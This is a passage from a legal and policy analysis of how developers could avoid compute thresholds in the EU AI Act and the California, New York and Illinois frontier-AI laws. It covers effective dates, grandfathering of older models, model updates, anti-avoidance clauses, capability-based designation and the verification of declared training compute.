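Records are harder to obtain. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Commission asked a Chinese provider for the logs behind its compute figure, the provider could be punished in China for handing them over without approval, but the EU could fine it for refusing. Requiring the representative to keep the technical documentation in the EU helps, because that documentation includes the training compute figure. The raw logs would still be in China, so the Commission might not be able to check the figure fully.

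SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for models that the government orders for its own use, and a developer might be tempted to ask for contract terms that create the conflict.

### Constitutional limits on the American states

State legislatures face a limit that the EU does not. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, American courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly burden that commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers raised almost all of the pigs in other states. The Court declined to strike down state laws merely because they have large effects elsewhere, but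 it distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it.

A frontier-model law is easiest to defend in court when it applies to models that people sell or use in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could protect its law from a challenge that it regulates conduct outside the state, and notes that California's law has no such clause. A Californian court could avoid the problem by presuming that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. A foreign developer would also need enough of a connection with California for a Californian court to hear a case against it.

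Congress could make the question irrelevant by passing a law that overrides state laws. A president cannot override them alone, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the RAISE Act was signed soon after an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI.

California could reduce its legal risk by adding one sentence that limits SB 53 to developers that are based in the state, or that train, sell or operate a frontier model there. It would give up almost no coverage, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Copying New York's clause word for word would be less effective, because the law would not cover a model that a Californian company trained and used only in another state.

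## Setting effective dates and the treatment of existing models

A law's start date is also a threshold, but a developer can avoid it by releasing a model earlier, without using less training compute. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. A company that first sold a model in Europe on August 1 has until August 2, 2027 to comply, while a company that released an identical model a day later had to comply immediately. Releasing a finished model a few days early is easy, so drafters have to choose carefully which event determines a model's date and how long older models stay exempt.

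### Choosing the event that counts

| Event | How a developer can move it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Begin a token run before the date and do most of the training later | Chip logs and saved copies of the parameters |
| End of training | Call the model finished and treat later training as an update | Later saved copies |
| First internal use | Give a few engineers an early version | The company's own access logs |
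| Release | Supply the model to one or two customers | Announcements, contracts and delivery records |

The end of training is the weakest choice, because developers keep training models after release and can call almost any point the end. First internal use is little better, because engineers try early versions while training continues and outsiders cannot see when that use began.

If a rule depends on when a model's training started, developers could begin a small run just to secure an earlier date, but a careful definition of the start of training can exclude such runs. The European Commission's guidelines define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run that builds its general capabilities, and they do not count smaller experimental runs before it.

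The EU dates a model by its release, the easiest event for outsiders to verify. Release means the company's first supply of the model on the EU market, and supplying a single customer can count, since the guidelines' examples include copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A company could therefore have delivered one copy in July 2025, launched the model publicly in the autumn, and claimed the 2027 deadline for existing models. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the model to be generally available before the cutoff date.

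### The timetable in Europe and the states

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of these models |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's law |
| August 2, 2027 | EU duties for models released before August 2, 2025 |
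| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's safety framework and audit duties |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and changed none of the European dates in the table. It amends the two articles that contain the Act's dates, but not their provisions on general-purpose models. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the change, still gives August 2, 2027 for older models. The Omnibus delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, by 12 to 16 months.

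Delays like this can reward companies that wait. The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk rules only after confirming that technical standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are harder to manipulate because companies help to write technical standards and could have postponed the rules by working slowly on them.

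The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before August 2, 2026, but their duties already applied in the year before that date. The provider of a model released in October 2025 had to meet them from the day of release, and the Commission can now fine it for any that remain unmet. Companies that were training a model above the threshold on August 2, 2025, and planned to release it later, were supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promised some leniency in the first year to companies that had signed its code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for showing compliance. The Commission would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented all of it.

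The Daily Herald reported that Illinois lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill. However, the final law delays only the framework and audit duties.

The state laws leave less room for grandfathering because many of their duties fall on the developer, regardless of how old its models are. California covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that finished training its only frontier model in 2025 became a frontier developer on January 1, 2026. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, so a company that stopped training before 2027 could argue that it is not covered.

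Whether a developer must publish a report on a model depends on when it deploys the model. A developer can avoid the report in New York and Illinois by deploying before January 1, 2027, but it gains little because California already requires much the same report.

### When an update makes a new model

Release dates matter much less if a developer can keep improving an exempt model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an uncertainty in the EU Act. Recital 97 acknowledges that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones, but it does not specify how much change that takes.

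As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises it, the Commission's view is that an update by the original provider is "never a new model". This stops the compute count from restarting, but it creates a loophole over dates because, under the guidelines, the 2027 deadline covers older models throughout their lifecycle, so each update keeps the original release date.

The state rules apply to each version of a model that a developer deploys. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill requires a report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". California and New York have similar rules. These rules prevent a developer from updating an old model indefinitely without a report, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois does not define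 a substantial change.

In the EU, an older high-risk system can stay exempt indefinitely unless its design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells a single unit before the start date, later units of the same type are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. By contrast, an older general-purpose model has until 2027 to comply, however much its provider changes it.

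A product's name does not show whether the product has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced "deepseek-chat", the name DeepSeek's customers use to call its model, through ten documented releases in 19 months. Of the nine model providers they studied, only two published a central list of which version each name currently referred to. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested in the published safety tests.

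Regulators of other products look at what a change does. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the manufacturer can then retrain the device's software without a new application if it follows the plan and the retrained software passes tests agreed in advance.

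Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar rule for AI models, under which an update would require a new evaluation if it moved test scores beyond a set limit, significantly changed which requests the model refuses, or gave it a dangerous new ability. Smaller shifts in behaviour would require only updated documents. This is better than a test based on added compute, because a short reinforcement-learning run can change a model a great deal. Its weakness, which they acknowledge, is that developers may tune their models to the chosen tests. A regulator would therefore need to rotate the tests or keep some secret.

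### A model released in July 2025 and retrained in 2026

Suppose a developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, released it in Europe and California in July 2025, and deployed a retrained version under the same name in May 2026. The legal outcome depends on what "retrained" means.

| Change in 2026 | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| New safety filter, same parameters | Same model, due August 2027 | Probably no report |
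| Short reinforcement-learning run | Same model, due August 2027 | Report if the change is substantial |
| Training from the old parameters, as long as the original run | Probably the same model, due August 2027 | Report |
| New pretraining run from scratch | New model, duties apply at once | Report |

Long additional training is the hardest case to classify in Europe. It builds on the old parameters, so under the Commission's general rule the result is still the same model. But the guidelines define a large pretraining run as the foundational run that builds general capabilities, and a second run as long as the first could fit that description. Another company that did the same training would pass the Commission's one-third mark for modifiers and have to meet the duties immediately. A drafter could remove this difference by ending the original developer's extension when its additional training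 passes the same mark.

Another problem arises when an older model crosses the threshold through later training. If its provider had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP by July 2025 and added 4 × 10^24 in 2026, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 would create a presumption of systemic risk, and the provider would normally have two weeks to notify the Commission. However, the Act gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply with its obligations, and the provider could argue that this extension covers the notice. The law should end the extension as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

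### Whether developers moved their releases

Nobody appears to have published a study of release timing around these dates. The table lists the best-known new models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released within two months of either of the first two dates. It leaves out minor and coding-only versions, and others might choose slightly different models.

| Month | Releases | Number |
|---|---|---|
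| June 2025 | o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro (final version) | 2 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Claude Opus 4.1, gpt-oss, GPT-5 | 4 |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 2 |
| January 2026 | None | 0 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 |

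The nine summer releases show no sign of a rush before August 2, 2025, since four came before that date and five after it. Google released Deep Think on August 1, but it was a version of Gemini 2.5, so on the Commission's reading it would probably have had the later deadline anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, five days after the cutoff, apparently giving up two extra years to comply. This is good evidence that the deadline did not drive the launch, though OpenAI has not disclosed which pretraining run GPT-5 came from. If that run had already produced a model on sale in Europe, GPT-5 would have been assigned that model's date, and OpenAI would have had no reason to hurry.

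In winter, there were six releases in the two months before California's law took effect and three in the two months after. These numbers look more suspicious, but a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time if each release were equally likely to fall on either side. Competition also explains the timing. The November models came out within two weeks of each other, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" over competition from Google. January is often quiet after the holidays, and the same companies released no headline model in January 2024 either.

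These companies would have gained little by rushing to release models before the effective date, because they already published safety documents with most major models. The list also cannot show whether a smaller developer moved a release, or whether anyone privately delivered a model to one customer before that date.

A count of releases around August 2, 2026 would be even less informative. The Commission gained the power to fine on that day, but developers had the same duties for a model released in July as for one released in September. A developer could have delayed a release until it was ready to comply, as the legislature wanted. Longer comparisons also need to allow for growth, since Kumar and Manning expected the number of new models above the thresholds to rise each year.

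### Weighing the exemption for older models

The fairness argument for grandfathering is strongest for record-keeping requirements. A company that trained a model in 2023 may not have kept a list of its training data, and it cannot recreate one later. The Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible for past actions. It also lets providers leave gaps in their data summaries where the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they disclose and justify each gap.

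This reasoning does not apply to testing a model, securing its parameters or reporting incidents. A developer can do all of these for an old model as well as a new one, and a model's release date does not change how dangerous it is. A full exemption also favours established companies, which can keep selling their older models while a new competitor has to comply from its first release.

The number of exempt models matters less with time. Kumar and Manning forecast about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and the 30 or so that existed in April 2025 would be less than a fifth of them. But exempt models will matter less only if developers replace them instead of updating them under the same exemption.

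A sunset date for the exemption limits the problem only if people are still using the models when the exemption ends. A two-year exemption may be too long. Abraham and Bucknall report that Cohere withdrew a March 2024 model from its own service in September 2025, after 18 months, and that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, about 25 months after its release. A model released in July 2025 could be withdrawn before the European duties apply to it.

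To prevent backdating, a law could require developers to register existing models before the start date, with proof of general availability and a hash of the parameters. Any model missing from the register would count as new. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The hosting company Replicate already identifies its models by hash, so the technique is practical.

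A change in the model's hash should not automatically end the exemption, because developers might otherwise put off safety fixes to keep the exemption. The regulator could instead approve certain changes in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does, and treat an updated model as new if it failed the agreed tests or if the update took it over the compute threshold.

The best general rule is to base continuing duties on continued use. For example, starting six months after the law takes effect, a developer would have to test and secure every model above the threshold that it still offers or uses internally, and report incidents involving those models. Only the duty to reconstruct old records would be relaxed. A developer could escape these duties by retiring the model, which would usually remove the danger as well. Withdrawing an open model does not remove the danger, because other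 people can keep using it. For open models, the law can still require the developer to test the model and publish the results, but not to secure copies it no longer controls.

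## Writing general anti-avoidance clauses

Specific rules on counting, attribution, territory and dates close the gaps that drafters know about. If a developer finds an arrangement that those rules don't mention, a general anti-avoidance clause lets the regulator apply the duties anyway. Tax, merger and banking laws have used such clauses for decades. Their main drawback is legal uncertainty, because a clause broad enough to cover unforeseen arrangements also makes it harder for honest developers to know whether it applies to their own plans.

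### Testing the developer's purpose

> The regulator shall disregard an arrangement if avoiding a duty under this Act was one of its main purposes.

American merger law has a similar rule. Companies must notify the government before large mergers. Under a regulation implementing the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, officials must ignore any device companies use to avoid this duty and look at the substance of the deal.

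Under a purpose test, the regulator must prove that an arrangement kept a duty from applying and that the developer chose it largely for that reason. A test that required avoidance to be the only purpose would be almost useless, since any company can name another reason for what it did.

The best evidence of a company's purpose is often what it asked its lawyers, but American courts usually let clients keep that confidential. European courts protect less of what passes between companies and their lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat advice from in-house lawyers as privileged. An American regulator would depend more on engineering plans and emails, which might show that the company cut a planned training run by a quarter the day after a meeting about SB 53.

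EU law also has a general principle against abuse. The Court of Justice applied it in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000) to a German company that claimed export subsidies on potato products it had sent to Switzerland and brought straight back. To find abuse, a court must conclude that the arrangement defeats the rule's purpose despite formally complying with it, and that the company artificially created the conditions for obtaining an advantage in order to gain it. The Commission might rely on this principle without a new clause in the AI Act. But courts have mostly applied it to companies claiming a benefit, such as a subsidy or tax relief, whereas a developer that stays below the compute threshold is avoiding a duty.

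A purpose test makes the law less certain than any of the other techniques would, because two developers with identical training runs can end up with different duties. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for taxes limits this problem by also requiring that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. A compute law could easily copy the panel, but the reasonableness condition would be harder to apply because AI training has few settled practices to compare an arrangement with.

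### Looking at substance instead of form

> The regulator shall apply this Act to what the developer did in substance, whatever companies, contracts or names it used. A step counts separately only if it made a practical difference to the training.

The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory wanted to get shares that her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. The Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but held that the second company had done no business and that the transfer was not a real reorganisation.

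Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, transfers the parameters to a new subsidiary, and continues training with another 4 × 10^25. If the same engineers keep working on the same chips without interruption, the transfer changed only the paperwork. The regulator has to prove these facts, but it can do so from training logs and other technical and staff records, and it does not have to show why the company made the transfer.

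Uncertainty remains where a step has some substance. A subsidiary with ten engineers who adjusted the training data is harder to disregard than an empty one. Congress wrote its version of the tax doctrine into statute in 2010 and set a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer had disclosed the relevant facts and 40% if not. The lower rate gives a company with a doubtful arrangement a reason to disclose it.

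Substance-over-form rules have no effect on a training run that really was smaller. If a developer planned to use 1.3 × 10^26 operations but used 0.98 × 10^26, the run used 0.98 × 10^26 in substance as well as in form.

### Adding related runs together

> Training runs by a developer, its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with them count as one run if they contributed to the same model.

Under this clause, the regulator must prove the relationship between the companies and the technical link between the runs, but not that the companies intended to avoid the threshold. The EU's merger rules use the same technique, treating deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal.

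Merger law needs a time limit because two deals may be unrelated. Parameters and saved training data show directly whether two training runs are connected, so a compute law can omit a time limit, which developers could wait out.

Developers lose little certainty, since they normally know which earlier runs went into their models. Most of the doubt is about the word "contributed", so the counting rules should specify whether it includes research experiments and teacher models.

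### Presuming that a model near the line is over it

> The regulator shall presume that a model is above the threshold if its reported total training compute is at least 77% of the threshold. The developer may rebut this presumption with an itemised account that the regulator can check.

The 77% figure comes from the Commission's 30% margin of error, because a model reported at more than 1/1.3 of the threshold may be above it. A law that required more accurate reports could use a narrower band. American courts generally accept a presumption in a civil case if the proven fact has a rational connection with the presumed one, and the margin of error provides that connection.

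The regulator has to prove only the reported figure, but the states would first have to require a figure from anyone above 77% of the American threshold. That requirement would create a second threshold, though developers would have much less reason to avoid it. If preparing the account costs $50,000, the arithmetic used earlier for the full duties implies that a developer would cut its training run by at most about 4% to avoid preparing one.

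Innocent developers would bear some of this burden. If 30 models are spread evenly over each tenfold range of compute, as in the earlier bunching example, three or four would fall within the band even if nobody was avoiding the threshold. Most of their developers should be able to rebut the presumption easily with only their ordinary training records.

The presumption helps against narrow counting and careless estimates, but a developer that deliberately stopped at 98% of the threshold can rebut it by documenting every operation.

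### Banning structuring

> No person may divide training among runs, models or companies to evade a duty under this Act. It is no defence that the person did not know the division was unlawful.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together transactions they know the same person made on the same day. In 1986 Congress also made it a crime to split up transactions to evade the reports.

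The second sentence of the sample wording is a response to *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Ratzlaf went to a casino with $100,000 in cash to pay a gambling debt. After learning that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reports and meant to evade them.

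The ban applies even if the money is legal, and this led to abuses. The Internal Revenue Service seized the bank accounts of small businesses that regularly deposited less than $10,000. A Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that most of the money in the sampled cases had come from legal sources. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money that came from a crime or that someone had structured to conceal another crime. A similar criminal ban in a compute law could frighten developers that train many medium-sized models for ordinary reasons.

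The comparison with banking is also imperfect. A person who splits $30,000 into four deposits still has $30,000, but a developer that splits a training run among four unrelated models gets four weaker models. Splitting helps the developer only if it later combines the parts into one model, and the aggregation rule covers that without proof of intent. Banks also report their customers' cash deposits, whereas a developer reports its own compute.

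The ban is most useful against deliberate schemes, because it can also apply to a contractor or executive who knowingly takes part. It should carry civil penalties unless someone also files a false report.

### One clause applied to four cases

A drafter could combine several of these techniques:

> Computation that a developer, its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with them used on the same model counts as one total. If a main purpose of how they planned, divided or ended the training was to stay below the threshold, the regulator may treat the model as above the threshold from the date of its decision. If the total is at least 77% of the threshold, the developer must show that it had no such purpose. Using a more efficient method is not evidence of such a purpose.

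| Case | Counted total | Share of the line | Who must prove the purpose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run planned at 1.3 × 10^26 and stopped just short | 0.98 × 10^26 | 98% | Developer | Covered, unless it had another reason to stop |
| Student of an unreleased European teacher | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% | Regulator | Covered only if the regulator can show that the company withheld the teacher to avoid the duties |
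| Affiliate's second stage | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% | Nobody | Covered |
| Honest efficiency gain in Europe | 9 × 10^24 | 90% | Developer | Not covered |

The most debatable result is that the composite clause covers the run stopped at 98%. The smaller model is almost as capable as the planned one, so without the clause the public would lose the protection of the duties and get little in return. With it, the developer gains nothing by cutting the run and might as well train the larger model and comply. Some would object that the developer did use less compute, which is what a threshold encourages. The developer could keep its exemption by showing that training had stopped improving the model, or that it needed the chips for something else. The clause would probably miss a careful company that planned for 0.98 × 10^26 from the start and recorded a commercial reason.

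Training the teacher in the second case used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the total leaves out because the developer used it on a different model. Keeping a teacher unreleased is weak evidence of avoidance, so the regulator would need more, such as evidence that the company planned one large model and then split the project into a teacher and a student after taking legal advice. A legislature that is worried about what the student can do, whatever the company's motive, should count the teacher's compute directly toward the student's total.

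The first sentence of the clause is enough in the affiliate's case. The group may have had good business reasons for dividing the work, but training the model still took 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The efficient developer has to answer the regulator's questions because its run is at 90% of the threshold. It can show that it uses the same method on all its models, including those far below the threshold, and that it sized the run to fit its budget. If it also shortened the run to stay below 10^25, the clause would apply to the shortening but not to the better method. Even then, the developer would have broken no rule before the regulator's decision and would owe no penalty.

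Developers would still face some uncertainty before training. The Federal Trade Commission reduces similar uncertainty in merger law by informally answering companies' questions before they file. An AI regulator could promise a written answer within, say, 30 days, which would bind the regulator as long as the developer trained the model as described.

### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

A general anti-avoidance clause is the wrong tool for a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold only because it was trained efficiently. EU law has a better one, because its duties ultimately depend on what a model can do.

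Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute presumption applies only to the first condition.

A model's capabilities can also trigger the duty to notify. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week deadline starts when a model meets the capability condition, even if it has not passed the compute threshold. A provider that stopped training at 98% of the threshold but knows that its model matches the most advanced ones should therefore notify the Commission. But the provider can easily say that it was unsure, because the Act gives no test score that settles the question.

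If the provider does not notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
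- its reach, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can designate a model without proving anyone's purpose or an exact operation count, but it has to know that the model exists and get enough access to test it. A popular model is easier to designate than one that a few customers use for dangerous work.

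Designation also gives providers less certainty than a numerical threshold. Article 52 partly addresses this by letting a provider ask for reassessment after six months, if it has new, objective and detailed reasons, and by requiring the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold, so nobody yet knows how much evidence it would require.

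The power has a firm legal basis because the Act grants it expressly. In *Illumina v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not review mergers below the usual thresholds when they were referred by countries whose merger laws did not cover them. The Court stressed that companies must be able to tell in advance whether a review applies. An American state that wants a power like the EU's should write it into the statute rather than expect its courts to infer it.

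Conversely, a provider above the threshold can try to rebut its classification by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. This gives a developer with a weak but compute-heavy model a legitimate way to avoid the classification, so it has less reason to dispute the operation count. The three state laws have no right of rebuttal, so the count matters more under them.

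One weakness of the EU standard is that it rises as the most advanced models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. A model that matched the best models of 2024 might no longer meet the standard in 2026, even though it would be just as dangerous.

### Duties based on the size of the company

A legislature can also attach duties to companies instead of models. A company above a certain size would then have to assess and secure all its advanced models, and cutting the compute used in one training run by a few percent would not exempt it.

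Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger. Any plausible spending trigger would cover Anthropic, including its Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Auditors also already check companies' accounts.

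The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, lists several tests of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training above 10^26 operations. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, described a ballot measure of this design that would cover a company only if it also controlled AI systems above a capability threshold defined by a new state commission. Requiring both gives a company a second way to avoid coverage, since it could meet every test of size and still dispute what its systems can do.

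Size tests mostly miss small companies with dangerous models, and under the revenue test in the state laws, coverage depends heavily on the threshold. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting, as one of several concessions to opponents. A company can spend billions of its investors' money on training long before it earns $500 million, so research spending is a better trigger than revenue for a young AI developer.

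A company can relabel research spending as product development or move it to a partner. A drafter should therefore count affiliates' spending and use a definition of research spending that the company already follows in its accounts or tax returns.

### A separate trigger for cost

Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and development cost, so that the duties apply if a project crosses either one. Compute and cost usually rise together, but a developer can trade one for the other, for example by paying people to write training data instead of generating it by machine, which takes a lot of computation but little money. A developer that spent $120 million on expert-written examples and used 6 × 10^25 operations for training would be below the American compute threshold but above a cost threshold of $100 million.

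California and New York once considered cost tests that worked the opposite way. Under New York's original RAISE Act, a model had to exceed both the compute threshold and a $100 million compute-cost floor, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also combined compute with cost.

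Requiring a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold raises the effective compute threshold. At the rental prices used earlier, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and in about two years it would pay for twice that. SB 1047 would have raised the effective threshold slightly further by increasing its dollar amounts with inflation. New York removed its cost floor in March 2026, which made its rule harder to avoid.

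With an either-or rule, falling prices matter less because the compute threshold still applies. The cost threshold needs protection against artificial prices, such as a parent company renting chips to its subsidiary for almost nothing. SB 1047 addressed this by valuing compute at the average market price of cloud computing when the work began. Human-written data has no standard price, so an auditor would have to look at the contracts.

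### Capability triggers, lower lines and updates

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes replacing fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on capabilities. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write the definition with industry and update it regularly. A capability test would treat two equally capable models alike, however their developers trained them.

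But a developer knows what a model can do only after training at least part of it, and may design tests that underestimate its abilities. Compute therefore remains useful as a first filter for deciding which models to test, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. A regulator could require tests for models above a fairly low compute threshold and apply the full duties only to those that do well. Avoiding the first threshold would then save only the cost of testing.

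Lowering the existing threshold, as Anthropic proposes, also helps with the largest developers, because a small cut in training compute would not bring their best models below 10^25. Smaller developers would then be the ones tempted to cut compute to stay under the threshold, so a lower threshold works best with a revenue test or a right of rebuttal.

Every fixed number also needs updating. At the pace of algorithmic progress given earlier, a legislature that revised a threshold once a year would need to lower it by about 60% each time to keep up.

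The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 and objects that legislators meant to cover only a handful. Keeping the category small would mean raising the threshold, while covering every model with a given dangerous ability would mean lowering it. A statute should specify which aim the regulator must follow, or the same dispute will recur with each update.

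The laws also differ in who can change the thresholds. The EU Act lets the Commission amend them, and names algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so, whereas in California only the legislature can. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Casper and colleagues suggest reviews every three or six months, which a regulator could manage but a legislature almost certainly could not.

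### California's November 2026 recommendations

On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and attempts to use AI to create biological weapons. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists the subjects the order covered as mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, but does not list a change to the compute threshold.

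The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's summary, it recommends that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The summary's list of recommendations includes no operation count.

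The phrase "all AI companies" could mean every company that develops AI. The compute threshold would then no longer matter for the baseline standards, but a start-up with a small medical model might need independent testing at every stage. The phrase could also mean only that the state should set one standard for the companies it already regulates, instead of letting each write its own. The sentence contrasts the state with "companies themselves", which fits this narrower meaning, but a developer could then still escape the standards by staying below 10^26. The legislature would have to choose between the two meanings when it drafts the bill.

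The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would apply to an activity, so a developer could not avoid it by using less compute. But if the law covered only systems that work "without human input", a company could avoid the cap by having one employee approve each step without examining it. A drafter should ask how much of the research people actually direct.

These recommendations have no legal force yet. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

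### The federal proposals

Congress is considering the same threshold. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, matches California's definition of a frontier model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

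A common definition would let developers avoid comparing several laws, but it would also spread any weakness in California's wording nationwide, including the doubt over whether an affiliate's compute counts. If a federal law replaced the state laws, New York and Illinois would lose their rule on groups acting in concert unless Congress adopted it too. Adding the aggregation clause to the federal definition would prevent that. Developers would lose little certainty, because the clause does not depend on their motives.

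## Checking a compute figure that a developer has declared

The rules in the previous sections work only if the regulator can trust the operation count that the developer reports. No meter records this count, so an auditor has to reconstruct it from other evidence. The result is always an estimate, and near a threshold, ordinary estimation errors can determine whether the law applies.

### What developers must declare, and when

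In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP condition or learning that it will. A provider can know this before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

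In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose starting the two-week notice period when the provider has settled the model's configuration and committed the chips. Different parts of the study put this moment anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training. If it comes three days before training, a notice sent on the last permitted day arrives 11 days into the run, which may be more than a third of the way through. A provider that trains one model continuously has no such moment, so they suggest using the date it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

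The notice contains a total and a description of the method, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Providers must also keep records of how they made the estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Erben and colleagues would ask for more:

- the number and type of chips
- the expected utilisation and number format
- the shortest and longest planned duration
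- separate estimates from the model's design and from the hardware
- updates when training ends and when the model is final

These additions would be worth the small amount of extra work, because an auditor can do little with a total alone.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires developers to report a compute figure, so a state official who doubts a developer's claim to be below 10^26 operations has no filing to check and would have to obtain the records through an investigation. Illinois's yearly audits will not help, since they apply only to large developers that have already crossed the threshold.

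### Two estimates of the same run

An auditor can compare the two estimates introduced earlier, C ≈ 6 × P × D from the model's design and, from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

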